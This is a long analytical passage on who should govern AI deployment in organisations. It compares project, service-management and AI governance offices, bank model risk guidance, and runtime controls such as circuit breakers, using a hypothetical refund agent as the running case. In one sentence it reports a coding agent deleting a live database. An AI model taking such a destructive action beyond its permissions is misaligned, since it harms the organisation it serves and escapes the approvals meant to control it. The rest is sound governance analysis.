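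PMOs vary widely in what they do. In *The evolving mandate of project management offices*, Monteiro (2026) compared nine studies published between 2007 and 2025 and listed 29 functions. Six of them appear in all nine studies: setting a standard method, training staff, choosing and ranking new projects, monitoring projects' performance, reporting their status to senior managers, and taking part in strategic planning. A database of lessons learned appears in eight studies and a risk database in five. Only four mention reviews after a project ends, and four mention benefits management, which means checking whether a project produces the gains its sponsors promised. None of the 29 functions is to track how a delivered system treats people.

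A PMO's power to stop a project depends on its type. Cleveland State University's *Project Initiation* explains that PMI's sixth edition divides PMOs into supportive, controlling and directive ones. A supportive PMO only gives advice. A controlling PMO can also require teams to follow its methods, and a directive PMO manages projects itself. Many projects also have a change control board, which PMI (2024) defines as a chartered group that approves, delays or rejects changes to the project. The similarly named change advisory board in IT assesses changes to live systems.

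### What a service management office controls

Most guidance on service management offices comes from ITIL, a widely used body of advice on running IT services. Crouch (2021), who co-wrote one of the ITIL books, defines the office in *What value does a service management office offer* as an organisation formed to improve the quality, effectiveness and efficiency of a provider's services. According to the IT consultancy adesso, ITIL describes the office as a centre of excellence that keeps an organisation's service practices consistent and up to date.

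The service management office (SMO) is less common and less clearly defined than the PMO. It has no standard definition, according to QRP International's *What is a SMO?* (2024), and AXELOS's *The Service Management Office and ITIL 4* (2021) reports that such offices are often undeveloped or missing. AXELOS owned ITIL at the time, but its finding is based on one writer's work with a few companies. Where there is no SMO, the IT department usually does the same work, so the comparison with an AI governance office still holds.

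The Department for Education's *Service Management* (2025), a British government standard, lists nine service management practices. They include restoring a service after an outage, finding the cause of repeated faults, handling requests, setting service levels (targets such as how quickly staff answer a call), and "change enablement", which includes the gate. ITIL defines a change as adding, modifying or removing "anything that could have a direct or indirect effect on services", as quoted in AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*. Change enablement is meant to make as many changes as possible succeed by assessing their risks, authorising them and scheduling them so that they do not collide.

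Open Exam Prep's *Change Enablement* (2026), a study guide, describes three types of change. Standard changes are low-risk and authorised in advance, normal changes are assessed and authorised individually, and emergency changes cannot wait. The person or group that authorises a change, called the change authority, need not be a committee. EasyVista's *The Change Enablement Practice* notes that current ITIL guidance hardly mentions the change advisory board and favours delegated authority, peer review and automation.

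The work of PMOs and service management offices often meets at launch. AXELOS's *Getting the PMO and SMO to collaborate and capitalize on innovation* (2020) warns that a PMO working alone can end up "building and deploying new things but then walking away". The service management office stays involved after launch.

### The three offices side by side

The table describes typical offices. Real ones overlap, and some organisations give one office another's duties.

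| | PMO | Service management office | AI governance office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of control | A project with an end date | A running service and each change to it | A use of AI and its effects on people |
| Question at the gate | Is the project worth its cost, and can the team deliver it? | Can this change go live without disrupting the service? | Is this use acceptable for the people it affects, and on what conditions? |
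| Evidence required | Business case, plan, budget, progress so far | Risk assessment, test results, a slot in the schedule, a plan for reversing the change | Impact assessment, error rates for different groups, results of staged attacks, limits on permissions |
| Authority to stop | From none (supportive) to full control (directive) | The change authority can refuse a change | From advice to a veto, sometimes with power to suspend a live system |
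| Time horizon | Until delivery, or until the promised benefits arrive | As long as the service runs | From the first request until withdrawal |
| Measure of success | On time, within budget, to specification | Few failed changes, short outages, service levels met | Fewer and smaller harms |
| Records kept | Plans, status reports, approved budgets, lessons learned | Change records, incident records, service levels | AI inventory, assessments, signed decisions, waivers, monitoring logs |

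Of the features compared, the offices differ least in authority. A directive PMO has more power over an AI project than an AI governance office that can only advise. Their measures of success differ more, because a PMO can count late projects and a service office can count outages, while an AI governance office cannot count the many harms to customers that go unreported. *The Evolution of the PMO* (Kohli, 2025) describes traditional PMOs as judging success by strict adherence to budget, schedule and procedure. PMI's newer emphasis on value would broaden those measures if someone stayed after the project ended to assess its value.

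### The refund agent at three gates

The homeware retailer's refund agent can satisfy the first two offices and still be unfit to use. Suppose the project has 20 weeks and a budget of $400,000. Halfway through, the team has spent $200,000 and completed work budgeted at $210,000, against a planned $200,000. PMI calls the $210,000 earned value. Dividing it by the $200,000 spent gives 1.05, so each dollar has bought $1.05 of planned work. Dividing it by the $200,000 planned also gives 1.05, so the team is slightly ahead of schedule. The team finishes in week 20 for $390,000, and the PMO approves the launch.

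The service office then receives a change request. The team has tested the connection to the payment system and scheduled the launch for six o'clock on a Tuesday morning, when few customers are online. It also has a back-out plan, the steps for reversing a change that goes wrong, which lets an engineer send all customers back to human clerks within five minutes. MindMesh Academy's *Change Enablement*, another study guide, lists such a plan as part of a properly authorised change. The change authority approves the request, and the agent goes live without an outage.

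In the pre-launch test on 500 past requests, the agent disagreed with senior staff on ten, which met the pass mark. Suppose 450 of the requests came from customers who write fluent English, with three errors among them, and 50 came from customers who write it hesitantly, with seven. The error rates are then 0.7% and 14%. Five of the ten errors are refusals of people who were owed money, and five are payments to people who were not. If the sums are similar, the total paid out is about right, so neither the budget nor the payment system shows that some refunds are going to the wrong people.

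The back-out plan doesn't help, because engineers use it when payments fail or the service slows down, and neither happens. After 5,000 requests at the same rates, the agent has made 100 wrong decisions, 70 of them affecting a group that makes up a tenth of the customers. Reversing the launch would stop further errors in five minutes, but someone would still have to search the logs for the customers the agent wrongly refused and pay them.

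An AI governance reviewer would ask for error rates by group, and seven errors in the 50 requests from customers who write hesitant English are far too many to put down to chance. The reviewer could still miss the problem if only ten of the 500 requests had come from those customers, because the agent would probably have made just one or two errors on them, which might be due to chance. The office would then have to ask for a larger sample of requests from those customers.

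A PMO or a change authority could ask the same question under the older methods. PMI's term "acceptance criteria" covers any conditions a product must meet before the organisation accepts it, so the retailer could have included equal error rates. ITIL (2011) defines acceptance as formal agreement that a service is complete, accurate and reliable and "meets its specified requirements". But if nobody has the job of thinking about customers who write hesitant English, the requirements may leave them out, and the agent can meet every requirement and still treat those customers badly.

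### Failures that the other two offices would catch

An agent can also treat customers fairly but fail for reasons an AI governance reviewer has no cause to look into. Suppose another team at the retailer plans to replace the order system in November. The refund agent, due in October, reads orders through a connection that the new system won't have. Each project looks sound on its own, but a PMO that coordinates projects and compares their schedules would see the clash and delay one of them, or pay for a new connection. The PMO might also discover that the marketing department is paying a second supplier for a nearly identical agent.

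A service office looks for other weaknesses. The retailer's contract with the model supplier might allow 3,000 conversations a day, three times the usual traffic. If 5,000 customers write in on the busiest day of the winter sales, 2,000 get no answer. Staff who manage service levels would have compared the contract with last year's peak. They would also check that somebody renews the agent's access credentials before they expire, and that the help desk knows whom to call at night.

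Faulty software releases can do great damage without any AI. In August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new trading code on only seven of eight servers, and nobody had checked the work. Old code on the eighth server sent millions of unintended orders. Having a second person compare the servers, a routine step in change control, would very likely have prevented the loss, but assessing the firm's effects on its customers would not.

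An organisation that moved all approval of AI systems to a governance office would therefore lose some protection. The retailer needs the checks of all three offices for the refund agent, though fewer than three offices could perform them.

### Where AI strains the older processes

People who write about ITIL disagree on whether its older processes are adequate for AI. Finister, in *ITIL AI Governance (Version 5)*, argues that existing governance frameworks were not designed for the risks AI brings, but gives no example of an existing process failing. Dion Training's *ITIL 5 AI Governance* argues that organisations can extend their current practices and don't need a completely new framework. Both have a commercial interest, since Finister is the lead author of ITIL's AI guidance and promotes its certification, and Dion Training sells ITIL courses. The disagreement is easier to judge one feature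 of AI at a time.

A model that generates text usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent built on one may refuse a false claim on Monday and pay an identical one on Tuesday. Change control commonly relies on running each test once. If the agent pays a certain false claim one time in ten, a single test misses the fault 90% of the time. Ten runs find it about 65% of the time and 30 runs about 96%. Ordinary software can also vary between runs, for example when two processes compete for the same record, but engineers treat that as a bug and can usually find and remove the cause. Many AI systems don't vary in this way. A credit-scoring model, for example, normally gives the same applicant the same score every time, so one run of each test is enough.

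The supplier may update the model behind the refund agent without anybody at the retailer filing a change request. ITIL's definition of a change is wide enough to cover this, and *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* (Mathenge and Hall) lists supplier relationships among the things a change can affect, alongside applications and infrastructure. But the process starts only when the person making the change files a request, and that person works for another company. Customers of ordinary online software have the same problem. However, a supplier of accounting software can list the functions it has altered, whereas a new version of a language model may answer differently on tasks that nobody at the supplier thought to check. The retailer therefore needs its monthly rerun of the scripted tests.

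An AI tool's performance can depend on local data. Suppose a supplier sells a tool that catches 90% of false refund claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. At a retailer where 10% of claims are false, 1,000 claims produce 90 correct flags and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the flagged customers are honest. At a retailer where 1% are false, the same tool produces nine correct flags and about 50 wrong ones, so around 85% of the flagged customers are honest. A project team at the second retailer that accepted the tool on the first retailer's recommendation would be misled, even though the supplier's figures are right. The sepsis model that did poorly at the University of Michigan's hospital is a real example of a tool that needed local testing. Ordinary software depends on local settings too, such as tax rates in a payroll system, but an administrator can look those up. Older statistical models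 have the same weakness as AI tools, which is one reason banks validate their models independently.

Programmers decide in advance which actions ordinary software, such as Knight Capital's, can take and when. An AI agent chooses its own steps, partly in response to text that strangers write, which makes change control harder. When a coding agent deletes a live database, as Replit's did in 2025, the deletion is a change under ITIL's definition because it removes something that affects a service. Approving the agent's launch doesn't approve the changes it makes afterwards. A service office could require a request for each change, but that would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent. It could instead authorise a short list of actions in advance as standard changes and have the systems block the rest.

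Dion Training's answer therefore works well for changes the organisation makes itself, such as a new refund limit, but less well for changes the supplier or the agent makes. To handle local data, the organisation mostly needs to add the right test to its existing process.

### Hybrid arrangements

Some PMOs have begun to approve AI. Lewis (2024), in *The Time for AI Governance Is Now*, uses an invented company to describe how this might work. A project manager who wants an AI scheduling tool applies through the PMO's intake process. The PMO assesses the tool and its supplier, defines acceptable uses, provides training and keeps checking that the tool complies with outside rules. Lewis prefers this to letting each team choose, though she accepts that it may slow things down. Her proposal covers only AI that staff use to run projects, so a PMO could follow all of it without identifying the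 refund agent as a risk to customers.

Boudreau (2026), in *Will the PMO Become the Center of AI Adoption in Organizations?*, predicts that PMOs will increasingly be responsible for governing AI in projects. Santosh Badgujar, chief operating officer of a company that makes laboratory devices, replied that his purchasing, quality and production teams had each adopted different AI tools with no shared standard. He saw the PMO as the natural place to coordinate them but asked whether most PMOs know enough about AI, and Boudreau agreed that this was a key issue. Using AI for its own forecasts doesn't give a PMO the skill to judge a hiring model. Even for that narrower use, Kohli found little or no peer-reviewed research that directly compares PMOs with and without AI assistance.

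An AI programme office is a PMO for a group of related AI projects. It typically tracks which projects are under way, shares engineers and suppliers among them, and reports the benefits to senior managers. In distinguishing programmes from projects, Walenta treats benefits that build up over time as the business of a programme, so an AI programme office has a reason to watch the refund agent after launch. PMI's term for the harm it might find is "disbenefit", a measurable result that one or more stakeholders perceive as negative. PMI advises managing disbenefits much as one manages benefits. But the office would have to count refused customers as stakeholders and look for them, and it has little incentive to do so if senior managers judge it by how many AI projects reach customers.

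The third hybrid adds AI review to change control. Under Dion Training's proposal, updates to a model's training data, configuration or decision thresholds go through the same risk assessment, approval and tracking as other changes to live systems. This takes little extra work, since the forms and the people are already in place, and it catches changes that an annual review would miss. In *ITIL AI Governance (Version 5)*, Burby, who is responsible for IT change processes at the food company Mars, recommends matching controls to the risk of each use, with human oversight and an "off" button for uses that could affect the wider organisation. Burby's examples mostly concern AI that helps staff assess changes, with a person making the final decision.

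Change control speeds up approval by relying on past experience, which can mislead when the change is to an AI model. Burby notes that a change can become pre-approved once it has been made several times and proved low-risk. This makes sense for restarting a server, since each restart is much the same. Five harmless updates to a language model are weaker evidence that the sixth will be harmless, because each update may alter different behaviour. Automated approval has a similar problem. A post on the community site of PeopleCert, ITIL's current owner, describes software that scores each change by past success rates, code complexity and infrastructure data, then approves the low-risk ones itself. Rewriting one sentence of the refund agent's instructions involves no code, so it would probably get a low risk score, yet it could change who gets a refund.

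In a hybrid built on a change advisory board, an AI specialist on the board will not see changes classed as low-risk if these bypass the board, as in current ITIL practice. The specialist would do more good by writing the rules for classifying changes, so that any change to an AI system's instructions, model or permissions goes to a person. Even then, only a change would trigger a review, so an agent that was unfair from its first day and never changed would not be reviewed again.

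### How one PMO's mandate grew to include AI

Monteiro's research covers 16 years at one European company, referred to as Alpha, and describes how a PMO can come to control AI. Alpha manages assets, runs hospitality businesses in several countries, and has more than 4,000 employees. Its PMO supervises all the company's projects, about 70 of which have their own budget in a given year.

| Year | Position | What the PMO took on |
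|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Inside the IT department | Status reports, monitoring and records for IT projects |
| 2017 | Inside the IT department | Standard methods, oversight of contractors, a first role in managing the whole set of projects |
| 2021 | Corporate level, reporting to senior management | A say in which projects go ahead, benefits tracking, databases of risks and lessons |
| 2024 | Corporate level | Recruiting project staff and setting their pay, innovation, AI |

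Each expansion followed a problem that senior managers had noticed. Before 2017 they saw duplicated work and delays. By 2021 a PMO inside IT could no longer oversee projects across the whole company. A board member told Monteiro that when AI arrived, the PMO was the only unit with enough maturity and a wide enough view of the organisation to govern it. The office kept its old tasks as it gained new ones, and Monteiro calls the result a layered mandate. Earlier researchers had often found PMOs to be unstable, with managers frequently reorganising or closing them, so an AI system may outlast the office that approved it.

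The evidence comes almost entirely from people inside the PMO or responsible for it. Monteiro interviewed the PMO's manager and the board member who oversees it for about 90 minutes each, surveyed the office's 23 professionals, and studied company documents. Where the sources disagreed, a group of five that included both interviewees resolved the difference by consensus. Some inconsistencies remain. For example, Monteiro's table lists choosing and ranking projects among the PMO's functions in 2009, but he writes that executives kept full control of those decisions. He collected the interviews and survey answers between March and July 2024, the year the PMO took on AI, so they can show little about how the new role worked out. The study has no figures on whether projects met their budgets or deadlines.

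Monteiro credits central oversight of AI with clearer accountability and more consistent standards, but describes no AI system that the PMO refused or changed. The table of functions lists the new duty as "innovation and operational excellence", and the three specialists who support it work on innovation and automation. Alpha's PMO gained power over which AI projects start, since the board member says that no major project now begins without it, but Monteiro does not say whether anyone there tests how AI systems affect customers or staff.

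Monteiro recommends that other organisations extend their PMO's responsibilities to AI instead of creating separate structures. Alpha's PMO had 15 years of experience and had already left the IT department when it received the AI mandate, so the advice may not suit a PMO that has less experience or lacks independence because it still reports to the head of IT.

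## Three views on who should control AI deployment

Monteiro's advice to extend the PMO is one version of the common view that organisations should govern AI through their existing units. Others want a separate office. A third group would rely more on product teams and on controls inside the AI systems, which can act after launch. Few in any group deny that someone independent should review the riskiest systems. They disagree about who should do most of the work and at what point in a system's life.

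### The case for a dedicated office

*The Case for Treating AI Governance as a Standalone Imperative* (SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich, 2026) calls a central, dedicated function "the most sustainable and effective solution for managing AI at-scale". SchianodiCola is an adviser at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and Sethaphanich is a senior lawyer for AI governance at McDonald's. The IAPP, which first published the article, describes itself as policy neutral. It also runs the AI governance certificate that Sethaphanich holds, so it gains if the field becomes a profession of its own.

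They argue that privacy teams oversee flows of data and security teams oversee software, whereas an AI reviewer oversees a use of AI, including its business purpose, the model and the data behind it. Suppose the homeware retailer uses one supplier's model both to draft marketing emails and to run the refund agent. Because both uses share the same software and perhaps the same customer records, the security and privacy teams might reasonably clear them together. But a wrongly refused refund is more serious than a bad email because it costs a customer money. A reviewer who looks at each use separately is more likely to notice the difference.

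SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich also name risks that fall outside the usual work of privacy and security teams, such as harmful bias, hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) and decisions that nobody can explain. AI also makes familiar risks harder to manage. To comply with the EU AI Act, for instance, an organisation has to connect legal requirements to technical controls and to evidence from a particular system, but lawyers often can't judge the evidence and engineers often don't know the law. SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich therefore want a central team with legal, technical and ethical skills, led by a "quarterback" who looks at AI risk across the whole organisation. The team would design the safeguards, enforce them and review every use.

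They think an organisation should first add AI to the duties of its security, privacy and legal staff. As AI spreads, it should form working groups and standardise its reviews. They would have it create this dedicated team only after its use of AI passes a certain level.

SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich argue mainly from skill and coordination. Independence may be a stronger argument. A product manager with a launch date has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favourably, and so does anyone who reports to that manager. Spink and Davis make a similar point when they ask organisations to keep the governance body separate from the teams that deliver AI.

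*Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite* (Schmitt, 2024) makes a related case for a chief AI officer. Schmitt, who works at Oxford and at Siemens's financial services arm, argues that chief information officers already have too much to do. The paper draws on a study by Bendig and colleagues, who used data on 503 large US firms from 2006 to 2017 to examine why companies put a chief information officer in their top management. Competitors' spending on IT, a lack of IT knowledge among the other executives and a strategy that relied more on IT all made this more likely. Schmitt thinks the same pressures now apply to AI. This helps explain why companies create such posts, but it doesn't show whether the posts reduce harm. Schmitt's chief AI officer would also lead the company's use of AI, so someone else would have to provide independent review.

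The best objection is that SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich have shown a need for coordination, and organisations can coordinate without creating a new unit. The refund agent would still need a privacy lawyer to check its use of customer records and a security engineer to test the payment connection. An office would coordinate these specialists but not replace them, and its staff may know less about refunds than the clerks do.

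US bank supervisors have accepted the idea of review by use. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's current name for AI in general. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises on AI contracts, describes the framework in detail in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The OCC suggests that a bank could keep an inventory of its AI uses, and that a use approved for internal research may need another review before it reaches customers. Yet it tells examiners not to treat AI as "a separate and distinct risk category". A bank could follow this framework with or without an AI governance office.

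SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich reply that people in working groups govern AI part-time and that nobody has the job of improving the process. This is a fair point for an organisation with many AI systems. Six people who each give two hours a month to a committee supply 144 hours a year, while the invented office with 300 requests a year needed 1,260 hours even after tiering. At that volume somebody has to work on it full-time.

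Their reply is weaker on when to move from working groups to a dedicated function. They do not say how many systems or how much risk would make working groups inadequate, and they give no example of an organisation that had fewer problems after creating a dedicated function. They also say that a "best-of-breed solution", the kind of product Credo AI sells, can supply the automation such a team needs. Their case may still be right, but it rests on reasoning and experience.

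### The case for extending existing functions

Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their work inside the drug company AstraZeneca. They write that organisations "do not need to invent or impose new corporate governance structures". Three of the five researchers were AstraZeneca employees who helped run its AI governance. The other two were academics who observed it between 2020 and 2022, and the company funded the research of one of them, Mökander. The researchers had close access, but also an interest in finding that the work had gone well.

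Mökander and colleagues mainly argue that staff may see a new policy as unnecessary if it duplicates one they already follow. A software team already writes down what a product must do, so the company can add its AI requirements to that document. A purchasing department already questions suppliers, so it can add questions about AI. Mökander and colleagues also recommend familiar terms such as "risk assessment", because these fit the company's existing quality procedures.

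They also want the same requirements for systems the company buys and systems it builds. Otherwise a manager could escape the rules by paying an outside firm to do a risky project. But AstraZeneca's business areas work in different ways, and the company let each develop its own AI governance. Mökander and colleagues propose auditing how each area finds and manages its risks, since one detailed rulebook is hard to apply across many countries.

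AstraZeneca nevertheless created new bodies, including its consultancy service and an AI board, and wrote a playbook for developing, testing and using AI. After the company published its ethics principles in 2020, about four full-time staff worked to put them into practice. In late 2021 an outside party audited the company's AI governance. The audit took about 2,000 hours of employees' time, in addition to the fee. At the 1,500 hours a year assumed earlier for a reviewer, that is 16 months of work for one person.

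AstraZeneca had a small central group of four permanent staff who wrote guidance, advised teams and monitored projects. That comes close to being an AI governance office, whatever the company called it, so the practical disagreement with SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich is smaller than the titles of the two works suggest. They differ in that AstraZeneca's group worked mostly through other people's procedures, while SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich want a central team that reviews every use and enforces the safeguards itself.

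The best objection to this approach is that it needs existing procedures and expertise to extend. Mökander and colleagues say that drug companies are well placed to govern AI because they have long handled sensitive data under strict laws and already have procedures for technology risks. But they also call AstraZeneca "highly representative" of firms that have adopted AI ethics principles, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. A homeware retailer probably has a purchasing form and a security check but nobody who has tested a decision for bias. Adding a question about bias to the form achieves little if nobody can judge the answer.

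Mökander and colleagues would reply that an organisation should look for gaps in its existing development and purchasing procedures, fill them with criteria for AI, and train employees to use them. That could work, but someone has to look for the gaps, and at AstraZeneca that was the job of four staff. The paper does not measure whether the approach reduced harm. They say this is difficult because fairness is hard to quantify and counting completed procedures can turn governance into box-ticking. They report neither the number of incidents nor any system that the company changed or refused because of its reviews.

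### How bank model risk management works

Banks offer a more developed example of controls built for older technology that can apply to some AI. Model risk management began with statistical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. On 17 April 2026 three US regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with the jointly written *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Advice on AI governance that cites SR 11-7 as the current standard is out of date. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

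The new guidance doesn't bind banks. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A bank that follows this approach lists its models and judges how much each one matters, based on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how heavily the bank's decisions depend on the output. A model that sets prices for a large loan portfolio needs a rigorous review. If a model matters little, the bank may only need to list it, monitor it and notice if its importance grows.

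Validation then tests whether the model performs as expected, generally before first use. It has three parts. The validator first examines whether the design makes sense, including the assumptions and the choice of data. In "outcomes analysis", the validator compares the model's predictions with what later happened. The bank also keeps monitoring the model, because its customers and the economy change.

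Suppose a bank lends to 10,000 people and its model predicts that 2% of them, or 200, will fail to repay within a year, but 260 do. If borrowers' failures were independent of one another, the total would usually vary by about 14 either way by chance, so a gap of 60 would be far too large to be luck. The validator then has to find out whether a worsening economy pushed many borrowers into trouble together or the model underestimates the risk of some kind of borrower. The bank may adjust the model, limit its use or build a new one.

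The agencies call the critical part of this work "effective challenge". The people who do it need enough expertise to question the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. An engineer from another product team may have the expertise and independence but no power over the launch, while an executive may have the power but be unable to read the test results.

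Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026), in *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance*, describe how one bank reviews a model that raises customers' credit limits. Small changes in the input had unexpectedly altered an early version's decisions, and the bank now uses a statistical model that staff can interpret. Its analysts write a "model card", which covers data quality, cases close to the cut-off and tests for bias. An independent model-risk unit reviews the card with help from credit and regulatory experts, and the model goes live only after internal audit has checked that the steps were followed.

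In another organisation that Lanzolla and colleagues studied, staff ran each new lending model on 100 existing client files, and the managers who knew those clients compared its recommendations with their own. When they differed, the model's builders investigated whether it had found something useful or picked up a quirk in the data. A sample of 100 takes little work to review, but if a fault affects one file in 50, there is about a 13% chance that none of the 100 files contains it. The organisation therefore repeated the sample reviews after launch.

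Supporters of a dedicated office and supporters of existing functions can both cite this precedent. A bank's model-risk unit is a specialist group with its own staff, much like an AI governance office. But the agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", so a bank could meet their expectations with reviewers in several departments. Researchers have separately studied whether banks with stronger risk functions lose less money, which is a better test than the wording of guidance.

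The precedent fits generative AI poorly, and the agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". Outcomes analysis can test a lending model because borrowers eventually repay or don't, but no such event shows that the refund agent wrongly refused a customer, so the retailer has to rely on its weekly sample of refusals. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A bank that took this literally could give little weight to a model that treats customers badly without costing the bank money, although other laws still protect those customers.

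American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complained that bankers had to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The OCC's November framework, which applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, partly answers that complaint, but it is for examiners and sets no new expectations for banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC meant to supplement existing practices rather than create a separate regime. Mayer Brown describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to publish such a framework.

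### Small organisations

The case for letting existing functions control AI deployment is strongest in small organisations, and supporters of a dedicated office partly concede this. SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich describe a central "team or role", depending on the organisation's size. The bank agencies generally let banks with $30 billion or less in assets rely on their ordinary risk management, unless their models are unusually numerous or complex. The OCC had already told community banks that its earlier guidance didn't require them to validate models every year.

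If a request takes about four hours to review on average, as in the hypothetical office, a company with ten requests a year needs roughly one working week of review. In a firm of 60, a team of four full-time staff like AstraZeneca's would be one in 15 employees.

A small firm can't easily set up an independent review team, because the same few people choose, buy and use its software. It can ask a manager who didn't request the system to review it, or pay an outside specialist to review the one or two uses that could seriously hurt somebody. The bank agencies accept outside help with model risk if the bank keeps proper oversight of the work. Someone at the firm still has to understand the specialist's report well enough to act on it.

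A company's size is an unreliable guide to its risk, though. A ten-person company that screens job applicants for large employers may affect more people than a manufacturer with thousands of staff and a few AI office tools. For such a company, the number of people affected is a better reason to pay for an independent review than its number of employees or requests.

### The case for controls in product teams and running systems

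Every arrangement described so far relies heavily on examining a system before launch. Lanzolla and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because many failures appear only when people use a system in real, changing conditions. They want organisations to build controls into everyday work, and write that oversight should "not sit as a separate compliance layer". They call their approach adaptive governance, meaning that the controls vary with the kind of system and change as the organisation learns from using it.

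All three are business school professors, so they have less to sell than a software company does. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed leaders and practitioners at Microsoft, Nasdaq, Barclays, Lloyds, Danske Bank, the financial software company Kyriba and Abu Dhabi's finance department. They checked their themes against public documents from more than 40 other financial institutions. Much of the evidence therefore consists of people describing controls they are responsible for, and nearly all of it comes from finance, where independent risk units already exist.

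Lanzolla and colleagues divide the controls into three kinds. Rules-based controls are limits and tests that an organisation sets in advance. "Ex-post alignment" means checking a system's decisions afterwards against standards that experts have agreed. Propagation-risk controls deal with errors that spread from one system to others, for example by mapping which systems depend on each other. The right combination depends on whether the model keeps learning in use and on how far its errors can spread.

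| | Errors stay within one task | Errors can spread across departments or companies |
|---|---|---|
| Model stays fixed in use | Rules-based controls | Rules-based and propagation-risk controls |
| Model keeps learning in use | Rules-based controls and ex-post alignment | All three |

The scheme is hard to apply to the refund agent. Lanzolla and colleagues class many generative models as fixed, because they don't change with use, and list customer service chatbots among the systems that suit rules-based controls. This implies that the retailer needs no ex-post alignment. But Lanzolla and colleagues also recommend ex-post alignment for generative AI, because the same prompt can produce different outputs. The second recommendation is safer, because an agent can give unpredictable answers even if it doesn't learn from use.

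The OCC similarly thinks validation at one point in time may be insufficient if a system's outputs vary or a supplier changes the model, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) from another law firm, Steptoe. It also suggests that banks consider controls that act while an agent runs, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. These include rate limits, which cap how often an agent can act, and circuit breakers, which stop it when some measure crosses a threshold.

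A committee that meets monthly can approve a circuit breaker, but the breaker can act much sooner than the committee. If the refund agent's usual 30 automatic refunds a day fall in the 12 busiest hours, it makes an average of 2.5 an hour. The payment system could stop the agent at its tenth refund in any hour and wait for a person to restart it. Chance alone would trigger this breaker about once a year. A thief with a trick that always works could take at most $500 before the breaker stopped the agent, compared with $2,000 under the daily limit.

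Some failures also come from how people use a system's output. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a global bank whose fraud detection AI made technically sound predictions. But alerts went to the wrong team or to two teams at once, and customer service staff sometimes contacted clients before the fraud team had confirmed anything. The bank mapped the path of an alert and decided who was responsible at each step. For instance, fraud analysts gained clearer authority to close weak alerts, and customer service waited for their review. A reviewer who tested only the model before launch would probably have approved it. The bank still needed someone who could look across all of these teams, because no single team was in a position to do so.

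Complaints about slow approval are older than AI, as ITIL's move away from change advisory boards shows. They matter more if a team rewrites an agent's instructions every week and each rewrite waits a month for approval, because the team either stops improving the agent or makes changes without approval. Lanzolla and colleagues don't measure how long approvals take, so their interviews can't show how common this is.

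The strongest objection is that the people who run a system would also control its safeguards. In December the refund agent's traffic might triple, to 7.5 automatic refunds an hour, and the circuit breaker would then trip falsely two or three times a day. The product manager might sensibly raise the threshold from ten to 20, or might remove it until January because customers are complaining. People outside the team might not know which. The breaker also fails to detect customers who were wrongly refused refunds, as do the retailer's financial alarms.

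Monitoring can also overwhelm the people who do it. Nasdaq's AI for detecting market manipulation can generate hundreds of high-risk alerts a second. Even 100 a second would add up to 2.3 million alerts over a trading day of six and a half hours. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 39,000 hours, or nearly 5,000 people working eight-hour days. Lanzolla and colleagues acknowledge that surges can overwhelm the teams and increase errors, but they also write that Nasdaq's experts assess each alert, which can't be true at that rate for long. Either such surges are brief or software groups and discards most alerts before anyone sees them.

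They answer the objection about independence by keeping independent people involved. At one global bank, a committee sets the risk tier and required controls for each AI use and decides who may approve changes to it. Engineers build these decisions into the lending software, so loan managers can't skip model validation, and an exception needs the agreement of both the business and the risk department. This is a good answer, but it brings back a central committee, because a body outside the product team decides the rules that the software enforces at every loan.

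They also accept that some errors will reach customers and want organisations to detect and correct them quickly. That is reasonable for refunds, because the retailer can apologise and pay, but much less so for a system that helps decide who gets an operation. The OCC similarly ties the amount of human involvement to a system's autonomy, the consequences of its actions and whether anyone can reverse them. It also warns that a person who merely clicks to approve provides little oversight.

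### Where the views are compatible, and where they part

One organisation can combine much of all three views, and a written purpose for each system is a simple way to connect them. The OCC suggests that a bank may document what a system is and isn't designed to do, in terms that staff can test, before deployment and again after a material change. A central reviewer can approve that document, the purchasing or security team can check the supplier against it, and the running system can enforce it. If the retailer approves its agent only for questions and refunds, and the agent changes a delivery address, the monitoring should flag a breach even if the new address is correct. The OCC also suggests that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure, however reasonable the result.

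Organisations have to choose between these views when money or authority is limited. If the retailer can afford to hire only one more person, it could choose a reviewer for an AI governance office, a specialist who teaches the purchasing and privacy teams to assess AI, or an engineer who builds limits into the payment system. Each would probably prevent some harm that the others would miss. The retailer also has to decide who can stop the agent when the head of sales objects, and the views are hardest to combine on this question. SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich would let the central team enforce its safeguards, while Mökander and colleagues would put more of that responsibility on managers in each business area.

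Which choice is better depends on four questions of fact, and each view relies on different answers.

| Question | Dedicated office | Existing functions | Product teams and running systems |
|---|---|---|---|
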